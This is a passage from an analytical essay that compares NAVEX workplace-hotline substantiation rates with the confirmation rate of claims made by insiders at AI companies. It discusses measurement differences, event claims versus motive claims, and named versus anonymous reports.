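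NAVEX's 44% and the 32% of parts confirmed here measure different things. NAVEX counts a report as substantiated if it proves even partly correct, which is closer to counting by episode. It also leaves out reports with insufficient information, and most of the contested claims in this table lack sufficient information. Applying NAVEX's formula to the 58 parts would exclude the contested and open ones, leaving 18 confirmed and 0 refuted. The resulting rate of 100% would not mean that insiders at AI companies are always right.

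Different people also judge the claims. At most employers, an investigator can open files and question colleagues, while the public depends on what a company admits or a court reveals. But the employer is judging a complaint about itself, which may make it too lenient, especially when the complaint concerns senior managers. Most of the complaints are also about subjects unlike AI safety, and the largest category is workplace conduct, such as rudeness and discrimination.

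In NAVEX's data, employers substantiated 69% of reports about product quality and safety and 74% of those about misused assets, but only 32% of discrimination reports and 16% of retaliation reports. The last two usually require proof of why someone acted. The difference resembles the gap between claims about events and claims about motives at AI companies, and it appears even though the employers' investigators had access to the files. Employers may also be especially reluctant to find that they punished someone for speaking up, so 16% is not a reliable estimate of the probability that OpenAI's dismissed researchers are right.

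Reports from named people also held up more often than anonymous ones, with median rates of 50% and 34%. But the person checking an anonymous hotline report may not know who made it, whereas most newspapers know who their unnamed sources are. The median organization heard back from only 31% of anonymous hotline users.
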